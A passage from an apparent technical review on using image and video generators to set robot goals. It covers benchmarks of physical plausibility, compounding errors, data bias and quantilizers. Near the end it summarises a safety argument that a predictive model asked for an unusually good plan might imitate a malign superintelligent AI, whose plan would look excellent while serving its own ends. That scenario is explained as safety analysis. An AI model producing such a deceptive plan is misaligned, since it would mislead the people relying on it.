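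Overall editing quality still correlated with success at about 0.67, so a leaderboard can help rule out poor generators, even if it ranks the best ones in the wrong order.

SGE-Goal's lead over Gemini disappeared on SIMPLER-Bridge, a simulator designed to predict how policies will perform on a real robot. Gemini succeeded in 12 of 96 episodes (12.5%) and the better version of SGE-Goal in 10 (10.4%), a difference that could easily be chance. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that Gemini's broader training helped with realistic objects such as carrots. They didn't test any of the generators on a physical robot.

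### Why errors grow in a chain

If Gemini succeeded on each task independently at its one-task rate, it would complete five in a row about 10% of the time (0.633⁵). It actually did so 4.4% of the time. The same calculation gives 21% for SGE-Goal, but its actual rate was 30.9%, possibly because some scenes were easier than others throughout. SGE-Goal's success rate on five tasks was about seven times Gemini's, while independent errors would have made it about twice as high.

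Much of this probably arose because the study used each generated picture as the starting point for the next. If the first picture moved the camera slightly or added a cup, the second started with those errors and could add more. The chain also didn't record what the robot had done, so if the robot dropped the fork, the next picture was still generated as if the fork were in place. SGE-Goal changes less of the scene outside its outlines, so it passes on fewer errors.

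Better goal images can't remove the policy's own mistakes. When given true goal images, the third policy, a version of the Octo model that received only goal images, succeeded on one task 36.2% of the time. It completed five tasks in a row only 0.3% of the time, even with true images at every step.

Ai and colleagues start each picture in π0.7 from a new camera view, which stops one picture's errors from passing directly to the next and includes the robot's mistakes in the new starting point. Chen and colleagues also take a new view at each stage in VerifLM, where the simulator check passed 17 of 24 trials with one plate and 13 of 24 with two. At the one-plate rate, two independent attempts would both succeed in about 12 of 24 trials, so there was no sign that chaining the stages caused extra failures. But they didn't test a version without the new views, so the result doesn't show how much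 difference those views made.

If someone wants to approve the whole sequence of goal images before the robot moves, the system has no new camera views from which to generate the later images. It can generate a provisional sequence for approval, then regenerate each image from the current camera view when the robot reaches that step and compare it with the approved one.

Redrawing can also go wrong because the view at the end of one step often looks like the view at the start of the next. A generator may then draw a subgoal that the robot has already reached and send the robot back. In *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation*, Gong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) address this by changing the training examples so that, for the last part of each step, the correct answer is the next subgoal instead of the current one. Without this change, average success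 on their simulated two-armed tasks fell from 74.5% to 72.9%.

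## Checking that the generated video could happen

A video plan can start with the real table and end with the fork in the right place, but still be impossible to carry out. The most common faults would cause different problems for a robot setting the table.

| Fault | Example | Likely result on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teleporting | The fork jumps from the drawer to the table | The arm has no path to copy, or it lunges |
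| Merging | The knife sinks into the plate | The gripper presses the knife against the plate |
| Floating | The glass hangs in the air after the gripper opens | The glass falls |
| Grasping without contact | The spoon follows a gripper that never touches it | The gripper moves and the spoon stays behind |
| Impossible arm motion | The forearm stretches to reach a far plate | The real arm stops short |

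### Why training permits impossible videos

People often treat video generators as simulators. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) traces this to an assumption that learning to predict frames also teaches a model how causes lead to effects. The training objective only weakly supports that assumption.

Every real video in the training data is possible, so a perfect generator would never make an impossible one. But the penalty for doing so is small. Suppose half of a generator's videos are impossible and the other half follow the real distribution exactly. The generator then gives each real video half the probability it should, and its divergence from the data is

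$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model})=\sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\,\log_2\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{\tfrac12\,p_{\text{data}}(x)}=1\text{ bit}.$$

That is one bit per video, no matter how absurd the impossible half is. The divergence in the other order, KL(model ‖ data), would be infinite, but generators aren't trained to minimize it.

Diffusion models minimize a squared error that is related to likelihood but not identical to it. This error also gives little weight to brief faults. A missing contact that covers 20 × 20 pixels for five frames affects about one pixel in 9,000 of an 81-frame video at 480 × 480, so a slightly wrong tablecloth could add more to the error.

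*K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2026) suggests a further reason, based on a theoretical result about diffusion models. The network processes all the frames of a clip together, so its number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can work through, however long the clip is. The final position of a row of falling dominoes, for example, depends on every collision. If this explanation is right, more data alone won't solve the problem.

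### Running the videos in a simulator

Dream.exe, the June 2026 benchmark that Zhao and colleagues used to compare instruction wordings, also measures how often a robot can do what a generated video shows. For each of its 101 simulated household tasks, it uses five steps to turn the generated video into robot movement.

1. The generator receives a picture of the starting scene and an instruction, and makes a video of the robot doing the task.
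2. Software tracks points on the gripper and the object through the frames.
3. A depth estimator converts these tracks into three-dimensional paths.
4. The relative motion of the gripper and object shows when the gripper should close and open. Notes on each task say how many times to expect this.
5. A simulated arm follows the path, correcting itself at checkpoints to within 5 mm and about 1.7 degrees.

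The table gives success rates averaged over the original and rewritten instructions. The last two rows use recordings of the simulated robot completing the tasks.

| Source of the video | One object | Several objects | Several stages | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeedDance 2.0 | 15.1% | 21.4% | 0% | 16.5% |
| Kling 3.0 | 12.3% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 14.6% |
| Wan 2.7 | 9.4% | 21.4% | 0% | 13.6% |
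| Wan 2.2 | 3.8% | 6.0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Wan 2.2, longer training on robot video | 2.9% | 7.1% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Correct recording, estimated depth | 76.5% | 38.1% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| Correct recording, true depth | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 98.1% |

SeedDance did best overall, and only Kling completed any task with several stages. Its 6.2% there corresponds to one success in 16 attempts.

The low scores can't be attributed to the generated videos alone. Even with a correct recording, the arm failed about 40% of the time, almost entirely because of errors in the estimated depth. On tasks with several objects, videos from SeedDance and Wan 2.7 reached more than half the success rate of a correct recording. Depth errors may cause more failures with generated videos, because the depth estimator was trained on recordings from a simulator and may work less well on anything else. Zheng and colleagues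 warn in their survey that errors in these intermediate stages can dominate the final result.

Depth errors don't explain most of the failures, though. If they prevented the same share of successes with SeedDance's videos as with the correct recordings, fixing them would raise SeedDance's success rate from 16.5% to about 27%. Zhao and colleagues report that grasps without contact and breakdowns in the arm's motion accounted for most failed attempts.

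Training Wan 2.2 on robot recordings raised human ratings of how stable the robot looked from 3.07 to 3.56 out of 5, but the success rate stayed at 4.4%. A shorter training run gave a success rate of 4.9%. With about 200 attempts per version, the test could have missed a gain of a few percentage points, but not a large one.

### Whether plausibility predicts success

Zhao and colleagues conclude that visual quality is a poor guide to whether a robot can carry out the actions in a video. Their main evidence is a correlation of −0.03 between physical plausibility and success across 11 versions of the generators. Two vision-language models each scored plausibility from only six frames per video, so a grasp that failed between two of those frames would be hard to detect.

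Four people also rated the videos. The paper says their ratings show the same pattern, but its published figures give a different answer.

| Rating | Correlation with success, all 11 versions | Without LTX 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, judged by models | −0.03 | 0.54 |
| Plausibility, judged by people | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Expected result on the robot, judged by people | 0.88 | 0.86 |

One generator, LTX 2.3, accounts for nearly all the disagreement. The models rated it the most plausible, but people rated it the least plausible, and it had the lowest success rate. Without it, the models' and people's plausibility ratings predict success about equally well.

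Eleven versions are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were independent, the range of uncertainty around 0.64 would run from about 0.1 to 0.9, and they aren't fully independent because three are versions of Wan 2.2. The figures are still evidence against the claim that plausibility and success are unrelated. They also suggest asking reviewers to rate the expected result on the robot, since those ratings predicted success best.

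This fits 1X's report that visibly bad videos almost never work, while plausible ones can still fail. One version of Cosmos Policy received the highest plausibility rating from people, 4.25 out of 5, but scored 2.08 for how well it followed the task. Plausibility is more useful for rejecting videos than for choosing among the rest.

Automatic judges need testing before they do either job. *WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues) found that no single vision-language model reliably predicted whether a robot video showed a completed task. The models had opposing biases, and combining their verdicts did not cancel those biases.

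### Measuring each violation in RoboProbe

A judge can do better if software first finds the frames where something may have gone wrong. *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni et al., 2026) checks for five violations separately.

| Violation | How RoboProbe looks for it |
|---|---|
| Object moves without contact | Finds when the object starts to move and asks a model whether close-up frames show the robot touching it |
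| Object appears, vanishes or duplicates | Tracks the object being handled and asks a model about the other objects |
| Object passes through a surface | Reconstructs both in 3D, finds the frames at risk and asks a model to judge them |
| Robot changes shape | Tests whether each part of the arm moves as a rigid body |
| Object changes shape | Aligns later views with a clear early view and compares them, then adds a model's rating |

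The rigid-body test finds the rotation R and shift T that best explain how a part of the arm has moved. For a tracked point that started at x₀ and is now at x_t, the unexplained movement is

$$r=\frac{\|R\,x_0+T-x_t\|}{L},$$

where L is the length of that part. Turning a joint leaves r near zero, while bending or stretching the forearm raises it. The final score comes from the worst frame, so a brief deformation still counts.

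Yang and colleagues compared the scores with human labels on generated videos, adding 130 real recordings that they assumed had no violations. They used AUROC, the probability that a video with a violation scores higher than one without. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect scoring gives 1. RoboProbe averaged 0.894, against 0.828 for Gemini 4 Argon given 16 evenly spaced frames. For objects passing through surfaces, giving the same model frames chosen by the 3D analysis raised its AUROC from 0.781 to 0.894.

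RoboProbe's lead shrank on another team's labels. It scored between 0.763 and 0.788 on three violations, compared with 0.736 to 0.780 for Gemini.

The human labels show which faults each generator makes. Each number is the share of its videos with the violation.

| Generator | Motion without contact | Appearing or vanishing | Passing through surfaces | Robot changes shape | Object changes shape |
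|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 19.7% | 12.6% | 10.5% | 73.8% | 23.7% |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 36.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% | 75.0% | 32.8% |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 43.2% | 15.9% | 11.4% | 91.7% | 29.4% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 44.8% | 30.4% | 21.6% | 55.6% | 46.7% |
| Wan2.2 5B | 80.5% | 56.2% | 53.1% | 82.4% | 57.6% |

The first three generators are built for robots and other physical systems. They were better with objects than the two general generators, but all three deformed the robot more often than HunyuanVideo did. The robot column leaves out videos in which a human hand or a different arm did the task.

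RoboProbe is less reliable as a filter than its AUROC may suggest. Each of its five checks flagged between 8% and 18% of the real recordings. If those false alarms were independent, a designer who rejected every video that failed any check would throw away nearly half of the good ones. That loss may be acceptable when videos are quick to generate, but not when each takes several minutes.

### What WorldPhy adds

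In *WorldPhy*, also from November, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 generators on 300 robot tasks. They trained a judge on human ratings to decide whether each video meets six physical criteria and follows the instruction. For six of the generators, the table gives the share of videos the judge passed on each physical criterion.

| Generator | Same objects and robot | Shapes and materials | Joints | No merging | Contact causes motion | Support and falling |
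|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | 94% | 98% | 99.7% | 99% | 85% | 85% |
| MiniMax H3 | 97% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 83% | 83% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 92% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 73% | 85% | 95% | 88% | 60% | 59% |
| Cosmos 3 | 64% | 68% | 85% | 72% | 58% | 57% |
| Wan2.2 5B | 68% | 75% | 82% | 77% | 56% | 56% |

All 13 generators did worst on contact and on support, which covers objects that hover, fall at the wrong speed or stop for no reason. Twelve did worse with grippers than with robot hands. A generator could follow the instruction and still get the physics wrong. One version of LTX-2.5 followed the instruction in 89% of its videos but passed the contact test in only 39%.

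The judge agreed with people on 73.7% of individual ratings, slightly more than Gemini 3.8 Flash at 71.1%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because the test had a balanced mix of good and bad videos. The judge's total physical score correlated with the human total at 0.62. However, it agreed with people least on contact (69.5%) and support (65.8%), the two criteria where the generators did worst. The order of these two criteria and small gaps between generators therefore mean little.

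The two benchmarks also give conflicting results. People in the RoboProbe study found a deformed robot in 56% of HunyuanVideo 1.5's videos, while WorldPhy's judge passed 95% of the model's videos on joints and 85% on shapes. Cosmos3 Nano ranks above HunyuanVideo in RoboProbe's human labels, but Cosmos 3 ranks below it in WorldPhy. The benchmarks use different tasks and definitions, and they may use different versions of Cosmos. A designer should test a generator on their own robot and tasks before relying on either ranking.

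### Standing on general physics tests

Physics-IQ compares generated videos with recordings of real experiments, such as falling balls and toppling dominoes. A generator receives the starting image and a description, then predicts the next five seconds. Four measures v compare its video with the recording, and the corresponding r values compare two real takes of the same experiment. In the 2026 revision by Rädsch and colleagues, the score for each video is

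$$s=\frac14\left[\min\!\Big(1,\frac{r_{\text{error}}}{v_{\text{error}}}\Big)+\sum_{m=1}^{3}\min\!\Big(1,\frac{v_m}{r_m}\Big)\right].$$

The first term measures pixel error, and the other three measure how well the place, timing and amount of movement match the recording. A score of 100% means the video is at least as close to the recording as a second real take is.

This revision, called Physics-IQ Verified, corrected descriptions or recordings for 57.6% of the test items and noticeably changed the ranking of six generators, so older scores aren't comparable with newer ones. In November 2026, O'Mahony and colleagues reported scores of 51.1 for FLUX 3, 50.0 for Odyssey 3 Pro and 32.2 for Wan2.2-14B. Their method raised Wan2.2-14B's score to 55.0 without further training. A language model plans the main stages of the motion, an image editor draws them one after another, and Wan2.2 fills in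 the frames between them. A person can also correct the drawn stages before the system makes the video.

Generators are therefore still far from matching a repeated experiment. The Physics-IQ score may be too strict for robot plans, because it counts departures from the recording as errors. Chu and colleagues point out that the same starting image and instruction can lead to several equally possible motions, and a robot could put the fork down by any safe route.

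VideoPhy-2, another common test, rates videos for physical plausibility without a reference recording. *PhyRubric* (2026) explains that VideoPhy-2's main score counts only videos that are both plausible and faithful to the description, because a nearly motionless video can easily look plausible. The test's automatic judge is a poor choice for checking robot plans. In the WorldPhy tests, the judge's scores correlated at only 0.09 with human ratings, and *PhyProbe* (2026) found that it gave both videos the same score in 81.4% of pairs in a set that included recent generators.

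### Rejecting and redrawing

The simplest remedy is to generate several videos and discard the impossible ones. If a fraction *a* of the videos is possible and the check is perfect, it takes 1/*a* attempts on average to get a possible one. Using an automatic judge to choose the best of eight videos raised FLUX 3's Physics-IQ score from 51.1 to 54.7 and Odyssey 3 Pro's from 50.0 to 54.7.

Those gains depend on both the videos and the judge. *GEOPHYS* (2026) separates their effects by comparing judges with an oracle that always picks the highest-scoring of up to 16 videos. If even the oracle's choice is poor, a better judge can't help. A robot designer can run a similar test by carrying out every candidate in a simulator.

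1X also uses its inverse dynamics model to reject videos with motion that its robot can't perform. A visual check can miss such motion, since a movement may look natural for a person but exceed the robot's joint limits.

Discarding impossible videos can change the mix of outcomes, as it can with goal images. Suppose a generator draws table layouts A, B and C 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Layout B has thin chopsticks, which cause many false grasps, so only 30% of its videos are possible, compared with 90% for A and 60% for C. After the impossible videos are discarded, the mix is 84% A, 8% B and 8% C. A system can avoid this change by drawing the final scene first, then redrawing only the route to it until it finds a possible one. It should discard the scene only if the scene itself is impossible.

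### Projecting the video onto feasible motion

Another remedy is to use the faulty video as a rough guide and search for a motion close to it that the robot can perform. *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (Ziakas, Bar and Russo, 2026) presents a version of this called GVP-WM. It needs an action-conditioned world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

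The system receives a picture of the goal and generates a video that ends there. It converts every frame to a list of numbers, z^vid, and then searches for states z and actions a that solve

$$\min_{z,a}\;\lambda_v\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left\|\frac{z_t}{\|z_t\|}-\frac{z_t^{\text{vid}}}{\|z_t^{\text{vid}}\|}\right\|^2+\lambda_g\|z_T-z_{\text{goal}}\|^2+\lambda_r\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|a_t\|^2,$$

subject to z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t), where f is the world model's prediction. (The actual model also uses a short history.) The first term keeps the plan close to the video, the second brings it to the goal, and the third discourages large actions. The search enforces the constraint more strictly as it goes on, so it starts near the video and moves toward a plan that the world model predicts is possible. The robot carries out the first few actions, and the system plans again from the new view.

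Ziakas and colleagues tested this in two simulated settings, with 50 start-and-goal pairs for each plan length in each setting. In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in Wall, it finds its way around a room.

| Method | Push-T, 25 steps | Push-T, 50 steps | Wall, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics, off-the-shelf video | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Projection, off-the-shelf video | 56% | 12% | 76% |
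| Sampling-based planner, no video | 74% | 28% | 74% |
| Projection, fine-tuned video | 80% | 30% | 90% |
| Projection, expert video | 98% | 72% | 100% |

Projection rescued many plans that inverse dynamics couldn't use. But on Push-T, the planner that ignored the video did better than projection with an off-the-shelf video. When the researchers removed the video from their method, its success on the shorter task rose from 56% to 68%, so the faulty video was hurting performance. After fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations, the generator's videos became useful, although the lead of 80% over 74% is only three more successes in 50. Projection had a clearer advantage in speed, taking 86 seconds per attempt on the shorter task, compared with 277 for the sampling-based planner.

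A projected plan can satisfy every constraint and still fail if the world model's predictions are wrong, for example if it predicts that the block will slide when it won't. The researchers haven't yet tried the method on a real robot.

### When the last frame is still usable

In GVP-WM, the goal picture comes from outside the video generator, so faults in the generated video don't change the agent's goal. In one example from Ziakas and colleagues, the method finds a workable route even though the video shows the agent in two places at once. It sometimes recovers when a block changes shape partway through the video, but fails when the change is too severe.

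The same idea can recover a goal from an ordinary generated video. Even if every generated route is impossible, a real robot may still be able to reach the final scenes. The system can then keep only the last frame as a goal image and let a planner find a route to it.

This works only if the final scene is possible, contains the right objects and is within the robot's reach. The last frame is still a usable goal if a fork teleports to the left of the plate, but not if a glass hangs in the air or the table has five forks when the house has four. The planner must also be able to fill in any steps the video skipped. If a spoon passes through the front of a closed drawer, the last frame shows only a closed drawer, so the robot needs a written goal specifying that the spoon should be inside. If the hard part is the movement, as it was with the bell pepper, the system needs another video or a policy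 that already has the skill.

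## Checking that the likely outcome is the wanted one

A generated goal can fit the room and be physically possible but still be something nobody wants. A generator learns how often outcomes appear in its training data. That frequency differs from how often they happen, because people photograph, film or write down only some of them. It also differs from how much people want them, because people live with many outcomes they wouldn't choose.

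Suppose 30% of dinner tables are tidy and 70% are cluttered, and people post pictures of 20% of the tidy ones but only 1% of the cluttered ones. Tidy tables then make up about 90% of the pictures, and a generator that perfectly matched those pictures would draw tidy tables just as often. This bias may help a robot looking for a goal, since people tend to photograph what they like, but it would mislead a robot that needed to know how much clutter to expect. Some pictures also show things that only suit the camera, such as flowers where the serving dishes should go.

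Selection can also remove whole kinds of outcome. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites a study in which AI-generated images of the Russia-Ukraine war left out death, injury and the suffering of children and refugees. The generators' filters, as well as the training data, may have contributed to this. Recordings of experts have a similar gap. VIPER's Pong videos, for example, don't show lost points.

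Harmful habits can be common in the data. Suppose 40% of cooking videos show a pan handle sticking out over the edge of the stove, where a child could grab it, because the people filming were thinking about the food. A robot that matches these videos will leave the handle there 40% of the time. Good outcomes can also be rare. A table with a space for a wheelchair might appear in one picture in a thousand, but a home where someone uses a wheelchair needs that space every time the table is set. A more accurate generator would match these frequencies more closely, so it would not fix either problem.

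### What a 10% share means

In the dinner table example, the generator draws layout C, the shared platter without cutlery, 10% of the time. That frequency could have several explanations, and the robot should respond differently to each.

| What the 10% might mean | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| One household in ten wants C | Find out what this household wants, then lay that every evening |
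| C is only a tenth as acceptable as a perfect layout | Lay something better, and use C only as a last resort |
| There is a 10% chance that C is the right layout tonight | Look for more evidence and consider how bad each mistake would be |

If the shares describe how many households want each layout, always laying A satisfies 70% of them. Drawing a layout at random in proportion to the shares satisfies only 54% on average (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Asking each household which layout it wants could satisfy them all.

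A generator's probabilities are a poor measure of how acceptable an outcome is, because they have to add up to one. If there were ten equally good and equally common layouts, each would have a probability of 10%, however good they were. Adding an eleventh would lower the probability of the other ten without making any of them worse.

If the 10% is uncertainty about tonight, the least likely layout can be the best choice. Suppose C is right only if a toddler is coming, because it has no knives. Suppose also that the penalty for a mistake is 1 point, or 20 if the robot puts out knives for a toddler. Laying A, the most likely layout, has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.2 points, while laying C has an expected penalty of only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 points.

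Counting a language model's answers may not even reveal the 10%. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of survey respondents and asked it to answer as each of them, 50 times per question. It gave the same answer every time for 57% of the person-question pairs. A robot using such a model to estimate what residents want could conclude that nobody wants C.

### Habit against instruction

Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 would follow instructions that contradicted the patterns in its training data. In recordings of table clearing, trash went into a trash bin and dishes into a separate bin. The researchers told the robot to put the dishes in the trash bin and the trash in the dish bin. They also asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the recordings only showed robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave.

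π0.7 got much further with both reversed tasks than the company's earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6. Generated subgoal images were critical for moving food from the microwave to the fridge. Ai and colleagues credit the image generator's earlier training on web data.

If they are right, the generator mostly introduced different habits rather than overcoming habit. The robot's recordings of this task never showed food going into the fridge, but the web has many pictures of it. Dishes in a trash bin are unusual both in the recordings and on the web, and Ai and colleagues don't report that the images were essential for that task. Subgoal images may therefore help most when a request is unusual for the robot but ordinary for people.

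Step-by-step instructions also helped. A person talked the robot through the microwave task. Ai and colleagues then trained a higher-level model on those instructions, and it guided the robot about as well as the person had.

These tests measure whether the robot follows an instruction, not whether anyone wants the result. Someone who tells a robot to throw away the dishes may have misspoken, or the dishes may be paper plates. The robot can't tell which is true from the generator's probabilities, but when a request has a very low probability, the robot has good reason to ask before acting.

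### Conditioning on quality labels

π0.7's training data included failures and clumsy attempts, so the most common action in a situation could be a bad one. Labels for speed, quality and mistakes address this problem, because prompting the model with a good label weights each action by how often it received that label.

Suppose 80% of recordings show careless shirt folding and 20% show careful folding. If annotators give the top score to 5% of the careless folds and 60% of the careful ones, asking for the top score raises the share of careful folds from 20% to 75%. The robot can therefore learn from all the recordings without folding as carelessly as most of them show.

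Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry folding by training models on the best 30%, 50% or 80% of their recordings, or on all of them, with and without labels. The models with labels kept improving with more data, even though the average quality of the data fell. Without labels, more data could make the model worse. This is good evidence that labels let a robot learn from mixed data, at least for a task like folding, where people can agree on what a good result looks like.

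The labels cover only what someone scored. The speed label came from the length of the recording, and people added fairly coarse labels for quality and mistakes. If nobody scored noise, asking for top quality does nothing directly to make the robot quieter, and could even make it louder. For example, if the robot slams a drawer in 30% of recordings, and slamming saves enough time to double the chance of a top speed label, asking for top speed raises the share of slammed drawers to 46%.

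A quality label also doesn't show whether the task was the right one. For example, a shirt can be perfectly folded when its owner wanted it on a hanger. Preference tuning trains the generator itself to produce outputs that raters score highly, so it also depends on what the raters notice.

### Samples that lean toward an ideal

Language models may already favor good outcomes without a label. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) found that their samples tend to shift from the statistical average toward an ideal.

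Their most controlled test used an invented hobby called "glubbing". They gave GPT-4 100 people's glubbing hours, drawn from a bell curve with an average of 45, and a grade for each person. Grades rose with hours in one version, fell with hours in another, and were best for middling hours in a third. They then asked the model 100 times for the average and, separately, 100 times for a sample number of hours.

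| Which hours earned the best grades | Average, according to GPT-4 | Mean of its sample numbers |
|---|---|---|
| More hours | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Fewer hours | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Middle of the range | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 could report the average correctly, but its samples shifted toward the numbers with better grades. They did not shift significantly when the grades were random or absent. The full prompts also included medical advice for or against glubbing, so the grades alone may not explain the size of the effect. The shift remained when Sivaprasad and colleagues told the model to make sure the sample followed the distribution, with means of 47.8 when more hours were better and 42.9 when fewer were. This is some evidence against the explanation that the model took a request to "pick" a number as a request for a recommendation.

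They also tested GPT-4 on 500 real quantities, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day. In separate conversations, GPT-4 gave the average, the ideal and a sample value for each. Among the 444 usable quantities whose average and ideal differed, the sample fell on the ideal side of the average 304 times, or 68%.

A lopsided distribution could explain some of this. Most people get few parking tickets and a few get many, so most people are below the average, and so is the ideal. In the exponential distribution, a common one with this shape, 63% of single draws fall below the average. Sivaprasad and colleagues averaged ten answers for each quantity, which would lower the figure to 54% if the answers varied like independent draws from that distribution. Averaging would lower it much less if the model kept repeating one answer.

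Their rerun of 40 questions from an earlier study of people raises a more serious problem. With the temperature at zero, all of the model's samples were between 2 and 4, whatever the unit, including 3 hours of sleep a night and 4 calories a day. Even so, the sample fell on the ideal side of the average in 23 of the 33 questions (70%) where the average and ideal differed. Nearly constant answers can therefore produce almost the same result as the main test. The main test may not have had this fault, but the glubbing experiment is much better evidence of a shift.

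In a medical test, GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. The recovery time it gave as ideal was usually shorter than the one it gave as average, and 26 of its estimates differed from the average in the direction of the ideal. A hospital that used such estimates to schedule discharges might send patients home too early.

The prompt in the glubbing test gave the ideal, but for everyday quantities the ideal was the model's own answer, which could be stricter than people's. Participants in the earlier study put the ideal share of high school students who drink underage at about 14% on average, while the model's answer was zero. Sivaprasad and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.02) between the shifts in the model's samples and those in people's. But so many of the model's samples were near 3 that this correlation is little evidence of whether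 the model's values differ from people's.

The researchers didn't establish where the ideals come from. The lean toward the ideal appeared in most models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and further training usually strengthened it. For Llama 3 70B, the share of samples on the ideal side rose from 73% to 78%. These shares come from the same test as GPT-4's 68%, so they have the same possible faults.

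A household's preferences don't affect a language model's ideal unless the prompt includes them. A designer can prompt the model separately for what is usual, for its ideal, and for what this household has said it wants. A single request for "a typical desk" may mix the usual with the ideal.

### A distribution, not an average

A model that shifts toward an ideal can still produce outcomes that are neither typical nor idealized. Lin points out that language models learn a distribution, including its rare parts, and so are not "the average of the internet", as they are commonly described. Bland answers often come from choices about prompts, temperature and further training.

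A designer may be able to find a rare but good outcome by sampling widely and selecting carefully. Lin gives the example of Bennett Miller, who made over 100,000 images with DALL·E and chose about 20 for an exhibition.

Lin also warns that a neutral model cannot be recovered from a tuned one. The original training data already reflect people's norms and omissions, and tuning changes the same weights that store the model's knowledge. Sampling more widely shows more of what the model has learned but does not make it representative.

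Jang and colleagues' results support this point but also show that changing the sampling settings may not be enough. They measured how far samples from one model, OLMo 2, were from requested distributions at different stages of its training. The total variation distance rose from 0.24 before instruction tuning to 0.44 after the last stage. Continued training of a different model on other kinds of text didn't have this effect. A designer who wants variety may therefore do better to use an untuned model or ask a tuned one to list several outcomes.

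### Staying near the typical

Miller could look at the pictures before choosing, but a robot usually needs an automatic score. If that score is flawed, selecting strongly for it can favor outcomes that score well because of the flaws. For example, if the score rewards clear table space, the highest-scoring picture might show all the dishes on the floor.

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. It ranks the outcomes of a trusted base distribution by their score, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. A designer could approximate this with q = 1% by generating 1,000 goal images, keeping the ten with the highest scores and picking one of those at random.

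*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the probabilities exactly. Apart from ties at the cutoff, an outcome x in the top fraction has probability

$$Q(x)=\frac{P(x)}{q},$$

where P(x) is its probability under the base distribution, and every other outcome has probability zero. Adding up the outcomes that make up any event E gives

$$Q(E)\le\frac{P(E)}{q}.$$

With q = 1%, no event can become more than 100 times as likely as it was, so a harm with a base probability of 1 in 10,000 can rise to at most 1 in 100.

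| Share kept, q | Greatest possible chance of a 1 in 10,000 harm |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 |
| 0.01% | Certain |

The probability of the harm reaches this limit only if every harmful outcome is in the top fraction. If the score is unrelated to the harm, the probability stays at 1 in 10,000. The limit holds even if the score is badly wrong, whereas an agent that always picks the highest-scoring outcome could then cause the harm every time.

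Choosing the best of n samples has a similar limit, because a harmful outcome can be chosen only if it appears among the samples. When 1X picked the best of eight generated videos, this could make any fault at most about eight times as likely. Miller's selection of about 20 images from 100,000 could have made a rare feature up to 5,000 times as common, but he could see what he was choosing.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal with a heap of apples, one of which is rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely to be fine, even if nobody has checked it, while searching hard for the apple that scores best on a bad measure might turn up the rotten one. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

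A generator may be a poor source of goals because harms can be common in its output. If 40% of its kitchen scenes have a dangerous pan handle, picking from the top 1% gives no protection, because the upper limit on the risk is 100 times 40%, which is more than 100%. The limit is useful only for harms that are already rare in the generator's output. It also covers only the choice of goal, so the robot can still drop a glass while carrying out a safe one. Repeated use raises the risk further. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 100 each evening and the evenings are independent, the chance of at least one accident in 100 evenings is about 63%.

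The same limit applies to good outcomes. If the ideal table appears in one picture in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 1% will choose it at most 1% of the time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this kind of limited optimization as an inefficient safety measure for AI in general, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where strong planning is harmless. The restriction may matter little for a dinner table with many acceptable layouts, but it would matter much more for a task where nearly every typical attempt fails.

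### Asking for an unusually good outcome

A designer can also specify the wanted outcome in the prompt, for example by asking for "a perfect dinner table". The generator will produce what usually accompanies those words in its training data. Suppose 2% of its training pictures of tables come from furniture catalogs and 98% from homes, and the word "perfect" appears in the captions of 60% of the catalog pictures but only 1% of the home ones. Then about 55% of the tables described as perfect come from catalogs. The robot may get a goal image with eight matching place settings and no room for food.

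*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) describes a much more serious version of this problem for powerful models that predict text or other observations. Someone might ask such a model for a plan that makes the future go well. The model predicts what would follow the request, and an exceptionally good plan may be unlikely to come from a person. If the model gives some probability to a dangerous superintelligent AI having written the plan, it may predict what that AI would write. The plan could look excellent but serve the AI's purposes.

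Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that such an AI wrote the document and 99% that a person did, and the AI would produce a plan of the requested quality half the time. If one person in five could write an equally good plan, seeing one raises the probability that the AI wrote it to only about 2.5%. If only one person in 1,000 could, the probability rises to 83%. Hubinger and colleagues point out more generally that asking for more means conditioning on something less likely, which adds to this risk.

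As with a quantilizer, conditioning on a result with a 1% probability makes any event at most 100 times as likely. This limit gives no useful protection against a dangerous author that already had a 1% probability.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that conditioning on a good outcome can still work much better than simply hoping for one when the model's probability that a malign superintelligence already exists is well below 50%. Their argument is theoretical and concerns models far more capable than one that generates pictures of dinner tables. For a household goal, people can avoid the milder catalog problem by naming ordinary things that someone can check, such as four place settings, chopsticks and no candles, instead of asking for perfection.

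## Generators tuned on human ratings and the tastes they carry

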